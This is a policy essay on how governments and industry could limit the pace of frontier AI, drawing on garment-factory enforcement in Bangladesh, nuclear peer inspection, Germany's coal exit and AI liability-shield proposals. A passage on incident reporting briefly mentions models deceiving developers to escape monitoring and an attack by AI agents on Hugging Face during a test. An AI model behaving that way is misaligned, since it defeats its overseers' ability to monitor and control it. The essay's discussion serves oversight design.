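Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 to remove this risk. Their press release, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), presents it mainly as a defence against distillation, in which a rival copies a model's abilities by training on its outputs. But the bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would also let companies agree to delay or limit the release, training or development of AI. The risks it covers include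 help with making biological or cyber weapons, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in a way that makes those outcomes likely.

The companies would have to send the Justice Department a written notice naming the risk and the scope of the restriction before they began. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that safety was their exclusive purpose, with no more than an insubstantial part of the action serving another aim. The attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies failed to prove this, or if the agreement would probably increase the covered risks overall.

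The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) lists Google and the advocacy group Encode AI among the bill's supporters. An article in Just Security supports the bill on the grounds that fear of competition law is a central factor keeping developers from slowing down together. Developers may overstate this fear because it gives them a respectable reason not to cooperate, but the penalties are large enough to make the fear believable.

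Opponents think the exemption would protect the leading companies from competition. The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable because companies that agree to delay their next models can sell their current ones for longer and postpone some spending, while customers wait for better products. A slowdown could therefore be profitable for the firms even if it did nothing for safety.

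The sponsors' summary lists price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts as conduct the bill would not protect. In the bill's text, however, that list applies to exchanges of information, not to agreements to delay. For delays, the public would have to rely on the exclusive-purpose test and the Justice Department. The notices would also be secret, so customers, smaller rivals and outside experts could not read them and warn the department that a restriction was too broad.

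Another objection is that developers do not need an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors about this, and one of the positions it offered them was that existing law can already recognise genuine, narrow safety cooperation. An account published by the FTC, a federal competition authority, describes how enforcers came to see more benefits in self-regulation. This is reassuring for joint testing standards, but much less so for a joint delay, which looks more like a cartel.

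In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt to attach an exemption to a defence bill. Even if Congress passed the July text, the law would only allow developers to make an agreement. It would not require any of them to sign or stay in it, and it would give a council no power over firms that refused.

A law modelled on FINRA's would make much of the exemption unnecessary. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that securities regulation displaces competition law where the two clearly conflict and the SEC actively supervises the conduct. If a regulator adopted the council's limit, the developers would be obeying a regulator's rule and not merely an agreement with their rivals. American law already protects their right to lobby Congress together for such a rule. A narrower exemption might still help while Congress works on the rule,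 if the notices were public, a regulator had to approve each delay, and the exemption expired after a year or two.

### Foreign developers and downloadable models

All three devices depend on a government's power over firms in its territory. An American licence could cover a foreign developer that sells in the United States. Large customers can also impose a limit abroad through their contracts, as clothing brands did with factory safety under the Bangladesh Accord. Neither method reaches a developer that earns its money elsewhere.

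Downloadable models are even harder to regulate. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, and anyone who has a copy can run it without the developer's permission and remove its safeguards. A licensing requirement can stop a domestic company from publishing a dangerous model, but a model can't be recalled once it is published. A government could instead regulate the cloud companies and model-sharing platforms that host foreign models. This would keep a dangerous model away from most law-abiding businesses, but an attacker could still download it from a site abroad.

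How much these outsiders weaken a limit depends on how far behind they are. Suppose the council delays a dangerous capability by *D* months, and the best outsider would reach it *B* months after the leaders. The world then gets the capability later by the smaller of *D* and *B*. If outsiders are six months behind, a three-month delay gains three months, but a one-year delay gains only six. The gain could be larger if outsiders copy the leaders through distillation, because slowing the leaders would then slow them too. It could be smaller if the delay drives researchers and investors to the outsiders.

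A national council acting alone can justify a short wait, such as the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes, as long as developers in other countries are at least that far behind. For a longer wait, it would need other governments to bind their own developers to it as well.

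## Inspecting firms and punishing breaches

A law can require every developer to wait 60 days before using a new model, but a developer that expects nobody to notice a breach has little reason to obey. The rule also needs inspectors who can find breaches and a body willing to punish them.

### The deterrence condition

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated offenders as people who weigh what an offence would bring them against the punishment and the chance of suffering it. The test of cost, under which the probability of detection times the penalty must exceed the gain, rests on the same reasoning. But a body that has proof of a breach may still let the firm off, so detection alone is not enough. Let *d* be the probability that inspectors find and prove the breach, and *i* the probability that the body then imposes the penalty. If *F* now includes lost business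 as well as any fine, and *G* is still the firm's gain, the limit deters the firm if

*d* × *i* × *F* > *G*.

Suppose a developer would save $50 million by skipping a set of required safety tests.

| Chance that inspectors prove the breach | Chance that the body then punishes it | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | $100 million |
| 50% | 20% | $500 million |
| 20% | 100% | $250 million |
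| 20% | 20% | $1.25 billion |

A body that has good inspectors but usually forgives breaches needs a larger penalty than one that has poor inspectors but always punishes. More inspections also lower the penalty needed. If each visit has a 20 percent chance of exposing a breach, three independent visits have a 49 percent chance, and a body that always punishes can reduce its penalty from $250 million to about $102 million.

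Raising the penalty works only up to a point. Officials hesitate to ruin a large employer, so a very high *F* can lower *i*.

### Two programmes after Rana Plaza

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, which housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed 1,134 people. Western clothing brands did not own their Bangladeshi suppliers, and the state was too weak to police them. Within months, the brands set up two programmes to police those suppliers.

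The Bangladesh Accord was a contract between trade unions and mostly European brands. Several American retailers refused to sign it because unions took part and because it exposed buyers to binding arbitration, according to Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024). They formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead. Its 29 member companies bought most of North America's clothing imports from Bangladesh.

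Under the Accord, independent engineers inspected each factory for fire, electrical and structural hazards. The owner and the brands then drew up a plan with deadlines and a budget, which the Accord published along with the inspection reports. According to the *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2022) of the International Accord, which succeeded the Bangladesh Accord, an owner who did not cooperate received a notice of non-compliance, then a warning letter from the brands, and finally lost the business of every brand in the programme for at least 18 months. Until 2019, the ban covered all the owner's garment factories.

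The Alliance had a similar penalty. A factory that failed to make progress lost all 29 buyers.

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Who governed it | Brands and unions, with half the votes each | Companies |
| Factories covered | 1,392 in March 2022, after inspecting or scheduling more than 2,300 | 600 to 700 |
| Repairs completed | 84% in April 2018, 92% of initial findings in March 2022 | 93% in late 2018 |
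| Factories barred | 204 by March 2022 | 179 by the end of 2018 |
| What unions could do if a buyer broke its promises | Take it to binding arbitration | Nothing under the agreement, which they had not signed |

The Accord's 2018 figure comes from Clean Clothes Campaign's *Five years after Rana Plaza, the need for the Bangladesh Accord persists* (2018). The Alliance's comes from its own final report, as summarised in The Financial Express' *93pc remediation of Alliance units done* (2018). According to the final report, 90 percent of repairs to the items most critical to life safety were also complete. A summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2018) lists 428 factories that had finished all repairs and 178 terminations, one fewer than Boudreau counts.

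On these numbers, the company-led programme did at least as well. It reported a higher repair rate in 2018 and barred at least a fifth of its factories, against about 9 percent for the Accord. The repair rates are not strictly comparable, since each programme counted its own findings and the Accord's figure is several months older. But similar results make sense, because both programmes threatened a factory with the loss of many large customers at once. For a supplier that depends on export orders, *F* was close to the value of the whole business.

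Some owners responded by moving. Anner (2018) found in *Binding Power* that the number of Accord factories in multi-purpose buildings, the kind that collapsed at Rana Plaza, fell from 155 to 79 between 2014 and 2018.

The two programmes differed much more in how they treated buyers. A brand could undermine the repairs by paying suppliers too little to afford them, or by ignoring a supplier that missed its deadlines. An Alliance member that did so answered only to other companies. In 2016 the Accord's two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, brought claims against two brands. IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration* says the dispute was over whether the brands had made suppliers meet the deadlines and had agreed terms that let them afford the repairs.

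The tribunal ruled in September 2017 that it could hear both claims, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018). The brands settled in December 2017 and January 2018, shortly before a hearing planned for March. IndustriALL reported that one brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a union fund.

The unions could therefore force a multinational company to pay without government help. But $2 million is at most about $13,000 per factory, which is little for a global brand, and the case took about a year and a half. The tribunal also kept the brands' names secret, which spared them most of the damage to their reputations. Two settlements do not show whether the threat made other brands behave better.

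### Factory owners join the council

Owners felt the Accord's penalty most and had no vote in the Accord. Some who had lost their buyers went to court, and in 2018 the Accord faced a court order that would have closed its Bangladesh office. Fair Wear's *Update on RMG Sustainability Council RSC in Bangladesh* (2020) reports that in May 2019 the Accord signed a memorandum with the owners' association, BGMEA, to hand its work to a new national body, the RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council. The council took over the Accord's staff and inspections in June 2020. Owners, brands and unions each got six of its 18 board seats, according to BGMEA's account in Textile Today (2021), so the unions' share of the votes fell from half to a third.

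Clean Clothes Campaign's *Backsliding Toward Disaster?* (2025), a memo written with two other labour rights groups, reports that the council barred 24 factories in 2021, 17 in 2022, 12 in 2023 and five in the first ten months of 2024. Warnings that precede a ban fell from 99 in 2022 to 18 in those ten months of 2024. The board had given factories under warning extra time if they showed willingness to cooperate or had corrected 90 percent of their initial faults. Almost every factory met the 90 percent mark, and the remaining faults could include a missing fire alarm.

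The 2019 memorandum also weakened the ban by no longer applying it immediately to an owner's other factories. In exchange, the owners' associations promised to withdraw the barred factory's customs permit within four weeks, which was meant to stop all its exports. Where the groups had complete data, withdrawal took more than 13 months on average. If the associations missed the deadline, brands were supposed to drop the owner's whole group, but the council never applied this rule. At least 44 of the 57 factories the council barred were still shipping clothes more than 60 days later, at least 13 of them to brands that had signed the Accord.

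The groups behind the memo are partisan, and two of them attend the Accord's steering committee as observers, but they worked largely from the council's records and customs data. Their weakest inference is that fewer bans mean laxer enforcement, since fewer bans could also mean safer factories. That alternative is unlikely, because about 1,009 of the council's 1,818 factories were behind schedule in early 2024, according to the RMG Sustainability Council's *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2025).

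Boilers were the worst gap. The Accord decided in 2019 to add them to its inspections, but owners refused to cooperate and some brands did not want to antagonise them, so the delay began before owners had seats on the council. By December 2024 the council still had not completed the required boiler inspections at 1,211 of 1,476 factories. A month later, a boiler that it had never reported inspecting exploded and injured at least 30 people. The council had agreed in 2024 to hire 27 more engineers. According to the RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026), inspectors had reached 1,302 of 1,387 factories with boilers by June 2026 but had verified repairs for only 13 percent of the boiler faults.

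The programme has survived. The council covers 1,773 factories, more than the Accord did in 2022, and has verified repairs for 81 percent of about 156,000 faults. *300 apparel brands and retails sign the International Accord* (Lawler, 2026) reports that a record 300 brands have signed it. The Centre for Policy Dialogue, a Bangladeshi think tank, found a small increase in accidents and deaths after the handover (*Emerging Concerns of Occupational Safety and Health of the RMG Industry*, 2023), but the pandemic disrupted factories and inspections in the same years.

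The council's engineers kept finding faults in buildings, so *d* in the condition held up fairly well. The board's leniency lowered *i*, and the customs arrangement lowered *F*. It was a mistake to let the owners' association control the final step of a penalty on its own members. The association has also tried to limit what the council can find out. In November 2025 it advised owners not to answer the council's questions about complaints unrelated to health and safety (The Financial Express' *BGMEA, RSC at odds over expansion* (2025)).

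### A randomised trial of enforcement

Neither programme had a comparison group, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement in their figures came from enforcement. Boudreau's trial can isolate the effect of enforcement, but only for one rule. Bangladeshi law requires factories with 50 or more workers to have a safety committee with equal numbers of workers and managers, which must meet and assess the factory's risks at least once a quarter. The state hardly enforced this rule.

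In 2017 and 2018 the Alliance let Boudreau choose at random the factories where it would step up enforcement first, from 84 suppliers employing nearly 92,000 workers. In the 41 chosen factories, it trained two worker and two manager representatives for two days, approved a plan of required activities and then monitored the committee for six months. The committee had to send evidence within days of each activity, and repeated failure moved the factory towards suspension. The other 43 factories had only the Alliance's ordinary monitoring until the study ended.

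After about five months, 56 percent of the treated committees had carried out a risk assessment, compared with 15 percent of the others. Legal compliance and physical safety and awareness improved modestly, by 0.22 and 0.16 standard deviations on their respective indexes. In the 62 factories with usable clinic records, the share of workers visiting the clinic each day fell by about 15 percent, though that estimate is borderline significant. Wages, employment and productivity did not measurably change.

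Officially recorded injuries rose by about a quarter, though the change could be due to chance. Boudreau attributes the rise to fuller reporting, because minor injuries increased while serious ones did not. On that reading, a body that punished factories for high injury counts would have punished those whose committees had started to work.

The gains came almost entirely from factories whose managers already met regularly with workers. Compliance rose by 0.36 standard deviations in those factories and by 0.08 in the others, where job satisfaction fell. A penalty can give a firm a reason to comply without making it able to. Three to four months after the intensive monitoring ended, the compliance gain remained, but the safety gain had halved and was no longer statistically significant.

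The trial was small and lasted less than a year, and no worker died in any of the factories, so it cannot show whether committees prevent deaths. Every factory already had an elected worker body, and almost all had a safety committee, at least on paper. The trial tested the effect of adding enforcement to the Alliance's usual checks, so it cannot show what the Alliance as a whole achieved. The Alliance helped pay for the study, although no funder could review or block the paper.

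Inspectorates that rely on documents can miss breaches. In 13 of the 36 factories that had received the treatment by the second visit, the committee had not carried out a risk assessment, yet the Alliance's records showed that all 13 committees had. Some factories had falsified the record, and in others the managers had done the assessment without the committee. Intensive monitoring had missed these breaches, and only researchers who visited the factories found them.

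### Peer inspection in the nuclear industry

American nuclear operators send inspectors to one another's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Joseph Rees's book about the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), is named for their motive. After Three Mile Island, operators believed that another serious accident at any plant could end nuclear power in the United States, so each company's future depended on its most careless competitor, which is Olson's condition in its strongest form.

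The institute has no power to fine or close a plant. It applies pressure in four ways:

- **Inspection.** A team that includes experienced staff on loan from other operators spends about two weeks at a plant, watching the work and questioning the people who do it. The institute then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5.
- **Shame.** Once a year, the institute has shown the chief executives one another's ratings with the plants' names attached. It does not publish them.
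- **Insurance.** The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires membership of the institute and uses its ratings in setting premiums.
- **The regulator.** The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can see the institute's findings and can shut a plant down.

Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company, shows how much the last of these matters. In Rees's account, the institute criticised the plant for years, but its managers changed little. On 31 March 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut after a tip that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then pressed harder. Its president, Zack Pate, called the plant an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, and took the criticism to the company's directors. The company's chief executive and its president both left in 1988, and the first reactor did not restart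 until 1989.

Shame had thus failed against a company willing to put up with it. The regulator's order made the institute's opinion matter, because the directors wanted to reopen the plant and could not easily do so while their own industry said its managers were unfit. The commission also fined the company $1.25 million, a trivial sum compared with the value of two years of lost electricity. But the regulator had not done well alone either, since it kept inspectors at the plant and still needed a tip to learn that operators were asleep.

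Peer inspection can also miss a serious hazard at a plant that appears well run. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold the pressure. Neither the institute nor the regulator had caught it. American plants became much more reliable in the institute's first two decades, but the government tightened its rules in the same period, so it is hard to tell how much the institute contributed.

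The nuclear case does not transfer easily to AI. In the 1980s most American utilities were regional monopolies, so an engineer on loan to another company could share a better procedure without helping a competitor. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a rival's engineer on an inspection team could learn valuable secrets. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar on a small scale in the summer of 2025, when they tested each other's public models for dangerous behaviour, with some safeguards relaxed. They published the results, but neither company could make the other fix anything.

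### What an inspector of AI developers can see

In the United States, outsiders mostly see what AI developers choose to show them. The Federation of American Scientists says in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims for AI rest entirely on evaluations by developers or by vendors they select. This is overstated, since researchers test released models without being hired to, and since June 2026 the federal government has had a framework for assessing some unreleased ones. But developers can still set conditions on most of the access that matters.

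METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, has been unusually open about the conditions it works under. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let it read the model's reasoning and answered questions about how the model was trained. In return, METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's staff had to approve the report before publication. METR disclosed this in the report, but readers cannot know what a less candid evaluator has agreed to leave out. Researchers without an agreement rely on ordinary user accounts. Terms of service often forbid the attacks that a safety test requires, and a company can suspend the account of anyone who tries them, so in 2024 a group of these researchers asked developers for a legal safe harbour.

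The government's access is wider but also depends on consent. Under an executive order of June 2026, the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models have advanced cyber capabilities. It then asks participating developers to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before the first release to trusted partners. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the engineer Mingyan Liu objects that the same agency sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch an error. Liu suggests that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, assess the models while federal agencies keep the final decision.

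What an inspector needs depends on the breach.

| Breach | Evidence needed | Who can get it in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Weak safeguards on a released model | The public version of the model | Anyone with an account, within the terms of service |
| Releasing a model that is too dangerous | The model before release, with its safeguards removed | Evaluators whom the developer admits, and the government if the developer takes part |
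| Using a new model for research before the waiting period ends | Internal logs, records of computing use, interviews with staff | Outsiders to whom the developer or a whistleblower gives it |
| Hiding an accident | Internal incident reports | State officials, if the developer or a whistleblower tells them |

The waiting period that Amodei proposes is among the hardest limits to check, because a breach would happen entirely on the developer's own computers and the public model would look the same. An inspector would need a standing right to read the developer's logs, much as a nuclear inspector can enter the control room at night.

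The law relies on developers to report their own accidents. California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, but it defines a critical incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, counts only if someone dies or is injured. Deceiving the developer to escape monitoring counts if a model does so outside a test designed to provoke it and this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face injured nobody and began inside a test, so a developer could argue that a similar incident need not be reported. A council should also collect reports of near misses. Given what happened to injury counts in Boudreau's trial, it should not treat a high number of these reports as proof of bad conduct.

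### What an inspector could sanction

California and New York both cap the fine for a first violation at $1 million. The developer in the worked example gains $50 million by skipping its tests, so even if inspectors caught and punished every breach, the cap would have to be more than 50 times higher for the fine alone to deter it. These laws can still deter a developer that cares about its reputation, because a lawsuit by the state attorney general would attract attention.

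Suspending sales would cost the developer far more. If it earns $1 billion a month from its models, a 30-day ban costs it up to $1 billion. With a 20 percent chance of proof and a 50 percent chance that officials then impose the ban, the expected penalty is $100 million, twice the gain. The second probability is the weak point, because hospitals, banks and government offices would lose a service they use every day and would complain to officials before the ban began. A ban on releasing the developer's next model would hurt existing customers less, and the developer would still fear it because rivals would use the time to overtake it.

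Officials are also more likely to carry out a penalty if they do not have to decide on it case by case. A licence could state that a proven breach of a given kind delays the next release by a fixed number of days, unless the regulator publishes a reason to shorten the delay. The Bangladeshi council instead let its staff excuse factories that cooperated. In the United States, the regulator should impose the delay itself, given the court ruling against FINRA. Developers on the council could help write the penalty schedule but should have no vote on applying it.

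Whoever punishes a breach also needs inspectors who do not depend on the firm for their next contract. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers who opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. The value of the audits promised in the White House Joint Commitment will also depend largely on who picks the auditor.

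There is good evidence for not letting firms choose their own auditors. In a trial with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, compared auditors hired by the plants with auditors whom the researchers assigned at random, paid from a central fund and sometimes checked with a second measurement. The auditors hired by the plants tended to report pollution just under the legal limit when it was above it. The assigned auditors were about 80 percent less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from assignment alone. An AI model's capabilities are also harder to measure than a smokestack's emissions, so two honest auditors may get different results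 for the same model.

If the clearinghouse is optional, a developer with something to hide could stay out, as firms could with Responsible Care. A licence that required every frontier developer to use the clearinghouse would prevent this, and would let inspectors return often enough to be useful. Nuclear plants change slowly, so a visit every year or two has been enough to judge how well they are managed. An AI developer may train several new models in that time, so its inspectors would have to work inside the company all year.

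## Paying for restraint and fixing the dates

Besides using inspections and penalties to deter violations, a government can make a limit easier to accept by paying the people who lose from it or by letting it start later. Germany did both when it decided to stop generating electricity from coal, which supplied more than a third of its power in 2018.

### The German coal commission

The German government had first tried to act without a bargain. In 2015 it planned an extra charge on the most polluting coal plants, then dropped it after union protests, as Bajczuk (2019) recounts in *Germany*. On 6 June 2018 a new coalition appointed the Commission on Growth, Structural Change and Employment to propose an end date for coal power, help Germany meet its climate targets and find new jobs for the coal regions.

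The commission was temporary and could only advise, but its members bargained as a council would. The minutes of its first meeting, *Ergebnisprotokoll 1. Sitzung der Kommission „Wachstum, Strukturwandel und Beschäftigung“* (2018), include its rules. It had 28 voting members, among them representatives of industry, unions, environmental groups and the coal regions, and it met in private. Decisions needed two-thirds of the votes of those present. Officials from six coal states could speak but not vote.

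The commission meant to finish on 28 November 2018, but the premiers of the eastern coal states wrote to complain, and the federal government asked for more time. The finance and economy ministers answered questions at a session about a permanent fund for the regions, and a group of members began negotiating with state and federal officials. The coal states had no vote on the commission, but they could get better terms by appealing to the federal government.

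The commission approved the deal 27 to 1 on 26 January 2019, after a final session of about 21 hours. Clean Energy Wire's *German commission proposes coal exit by 2038* sets out the terms. Germany would close 12.5 gigawatts of coal capacity by 2022, keep at most 17 gigawatts in 2030 and end coal power by 2038. The government would consider by 2032 whether to move the end date to 2035.

| Group | What the deal gave it | What it accepted |
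|---|---|---|
| Unions | Early retirement, no compulsory redundancies, well-paid replacement jobs | An end date for the industry |
| Coal regions | About €40 billion over 20 years and up to 5,000 federal jobs | The closure of their mines |
| Energy-intensive industry | A recommendation of at least €2 billion a year to offset higher power prices | The loss of cheap lignite (brown coal) power |
| Plant operators | Negotiated compensation | Early closure |
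| Environmental groups | Large early closures, no new plants, and a statement that saving the Hambach Forest was "desirable" | A later end date than they wanted |
| Villages beside the Lusatian mines | No assurance that they would survive | Nothing, and their representative cast the one vote against |

Accounts differ on whether the commission named a total for the regions, but Agora Energiewende gives €2 billion a year, which comes to €40 billion over 20 years. The lignite industry employed about 20,000 people, so this was about €2 million per job. A 2020 law then set the lignite operators' compensation at €4.35 billion, with €2.6 billion for RWE in the west and €1.75 billion for LEAG in the east. The regions therefore got about nine times as much as the operators.

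The money went to the groups and regions where closures faced resistance. Unions had defeated the 2015 charge, and the major parties feared that closures would help the far right in the east. The commission also insisted that the funds come from the federal budget rather than an electricity surcharge, so no member had to justify higher bills to its supporters.

### Late and expensive

Critics object to both the date of the coal exit and its cost. Hermwille and Kiyar (2022), in *Late and expensive*, trace both faults to the commission's mandate. It tied the commission to 2010 climate targets, which fell short of the 2015 Paris Agreement, and support for workers and regions became the dominant aim. Oei, in *Germany's Coal Exit Law*, argues that the payments to operators and regions were too high. Most legal opinions of the time held that the state could close plants early without guaranteeing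 that their owners recovered their investment, as long as it kept the losses proportionate. The main dissent came from lawyers hired by coal and energy companies.

The commission's defenders can reply that no earlier date had a majority. According to Energy Transition's *German Coal Commission*, only about ten of the 28 members could be described as anti-coal. With everyone present, a decision needed 19 votes, so the anti-coal members would have needed nine more to pass an earlier date such as 2030. The remaining 18 members were one vote short of passing a deal alone, so the anti-coal members could have blocked 2038. They probably did not because, after 2015, few people could expect the government to close the plants without the unions' consent.

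The reply also applies only to the commission as the government composed it. In a Spiegel poll, 73 percent of Germans thought it very important to end coal power as soon as possible. Löw Beer, Gürtler and colleagues (2021) criticise the unclear responsibilities in the process and the privileged position of some members in *Wie legitim ist der Kohlekompromiss?*. According to RIFS, their research institute, they advise that future commissions have binding rules on membership and that parliament itself debate and decide such questions. Barbara Praetorius, one of the four chairs, wrote to an Australian parliamentary inquiry defending the process as a "role model" for a fair transition (Praetorius 2020).

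### Whether the end date held

The government began to depart from the deal before the law passed. The commission had wanted plants that were built but not yet running to stay shut, but the Datteln 4 hard coal plant opened in 2020. In an exchange reproduced by Greenpeace (2020), a questioner pressed Angela Merkel, then chancellor, on Datteln and the later closure of eastern lignite plants. Merkel answered that details such as mine ownership had caused some shifts, and that the government was following the deal in principle.

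After Russia cut gas deliveries in 2022, Germany let companies bring coal plants back from reserve for a limited time but kept the 2038 date. That October, the federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia agreed with RWE to end lignite power there by March 2030, eight years early. RWE got no extra compensation, but two of its units ran until 2024 instead of closing in 2022, and it could dig up the village of Lützerath for the lignite underneath. The government could also decide by 2026 whether to keep some plants available after 2030, according to The Express Tribune's *Germany may continue to run some coal plants* (2026).

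In August 2026 RWE's chief executive, Markus Krebber, said the company was keeping to its 2030 coal exit because a contract clearly settled the date, though three units would go into reserve for three years (trend's *Deutsche RWE hält an Kohleausstieg 2030 fest* (2026)). By November, experts doubted the date because companies were building replacement gas plants too slowly (Breitkopf, in *Energiewende*).

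Coal plant closures are ahead of the national schedule, mainly for reasons outside the deal. Clean Energy Wire's *German regulator says no new coal operation bans needed as plants* (2026) reports that so many plants have closed voluntarily that capacity is already below the 2029 ceiling. The European Union's carbon price adds roughly 7 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour of coal power. That alone may exceed the full cost of new onshore wind power, which Clean Energy Wire puts at 4.3 to 9.2 cents. A researcher told the outlet that the market might end coal power around 2031.

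The 2038 date therefore looks weak if a limit is judged by whether it changes what firms would otherwise do. Taxpayers may be compensating lignite operators for closures that the carbon price would have forced anyway. But the carbon price was much lower in 2019, and nobody could be sure it would rise. Some plants also closed early because the state paid their owners to close them, through auctions that ran until 2023.

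The legal ceilings may still face a harder test. The war with Iran has raised doubts about energy supplies, and Chancellor Friedrich Merz has warned that shortages might force Germany to slow the closures. If gas stays expensive, coal could become profitable again, and the ceilings would then have to restrict plants that their owners wanted to run.

### How dates weaken a limit

A firm gives up less when a limit starts later, because future costs weigh less and the limit may not survive. Let *C* be the cost of the limit when it starts, *T* the number of years until then, *r* the firm's yearly discount rate and *k* the chance that the limit survives each year. The firm values the concession today at

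*C* × (*k* ÷ (1 + *r*))^*T*.

Suppose a limit will cost $10 billion, the discount rate is 8 percent, and the limit has a 95 percent chance of surviving each year.

| Years until the limit starts | Cost to the firm as it sees it today |
|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion |
| 5 | $5.3 billion |
| 10 | $2.8 billion |
| 19 (the wait from 2019 to 2038) | $0.9 billion |

An industry can therefore accept a strict limit that takes effect years later and give up very little, while the public bears the harm in the meantime. If the 17 gigawatts allowed in 2030 ran half the time, emitted 0.95 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and closed at a steady pace until 2038, they would emit about 280 million tonnes, as much as the commission expected Germany's whole energy sector to emit in 2020.

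Delaying a limit can also make it easier to accept. A power company needs years to replace a plant, and a mine worker close to retirement loses much less from a closure in ten years than from one next year. Denmark likewise set its livestock tax to begin six years after the deal. But a developer can hold back an unreleased model tomorrow without rebuilding anything, so it has a much weaker claim to a long transition.

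| Clause | How it worked in Germany | A version that resists delay |
|---|---|---|
| Long transition | The end date lay 19 years away | Ceilings that fall every year, with a regulator that must enforce them |
| Review | The government missed reviews due in 2022 and August 2026 | A stricter rule takes effect if the review is late |
| Exemption for existing plants | Datteln 4, finished but not yet running, opened anyway | The rule covers whatever is in use on a given date, however old |
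| Condition on other projects | The current coalition ties closures to the building of gas plants | A fixed date, with emergency use only from a reserve |

The missed reviews did little harm to the closures, because the ceilings keep falling without any new decision. They did more harm to the chance of moving faster. The government has to assess whether to end coal by 2035, but Clean Energy Wire's *Government pushes German coal exit stocktake to 2027* reports that it will not publish the assessment until 2027. It wants to see the results of its tenders for gas plants first. That is reasonable, but a reviewer can nearly always find a reasonable cause to wait, so a council should write its limit to tighten automatically and require a decision to stop it.

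The German payments also discouraged operators from holding out, because waiting would get them a worse offer. The commission recommended that compensation for younger plants fall with each year they stayed open. Since 2023 the regulator has been able to close hard coal plants without compensation, starting with the oldest. Lignite operators had until 30 June 2020 to agree terms, after which the commission wanted the state to settle the matter by regulation.

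The talks themselves can cause delay. In July 2018 one member of the commission protested that companies were making irreversible changes in the mining areas every day while it met. RWE planned to start clearing the Hambach Forest that October, and a court, rather than the commission, stopped it. AI developers could likewise train and release models while a council debated how to limit them. A law could prevent this by freezing the most dangerous step, such as releasing a model's weights, until the talks ended or a deadline passed.

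### Protection from lawsuits as payment

Rich AI developers have little need for cash, so some policy researchers have proposed offering them protection from lawsuits instead. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) suggests that the government authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers. A developer that joined voluntarily and met a "heightened standard of care" would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) over harm that users caused by misusing its models. Other laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection, would still apply.

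Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly to systems that developers update almost weekly, and that competing bodies could try different methods. He would certify companies rather than individual models, so that certificates would not go out of date with each new version. He also includes safeguards against certifiers competing to be lenient.

The voluntary design limits how strict the standard can be. A developer that expects to pay $300 million a year in misuse claims will accept certification only if it costs less than that. If the certifier asked for a delay costing $3 billion, the developer would leave and face ordinary lawsuits instead. Courts can't collect more than a company is worth, so protection from lawsuits is worth least, relative to the harm, for the largest disasters.

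Protecting developers from liability also weakens their incentive to take precautions. Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and prevents $100 million in damages that the developer would otherwise have to pay. A developer who is liable will take it, but a protected one will do so only if the certifier requires it. The standard therefore has to include every worthwhile precaution, even those nobody has thought of yet. Germany's taxpayers paid for its coal deal, but here accident victims would pay, and they are not represented in the negotiations.

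### California's Senate Bill 813

California considered a broader version of this bargain in 2025. As introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney, Senate Bill 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. The developer of a certified product, and any company using it, would have had a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage unless the misconduct was intentional. Fathom, a group where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill and told legislators that only a handful of organisations, including itself, could qualify as certifiers.

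The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), strongly criticized the bill. In its example, a taxi company noticed serious faults in certified self-driving software, used it anyway and killed a pedestrian, and the family could not have sued the company or the developer. Companies would also have a reason not to look for faults, because knowing about them might prove intent. Certifiers competing for customers would have a reason to lower their standards, and the attorney general could not change a certifier's plan.

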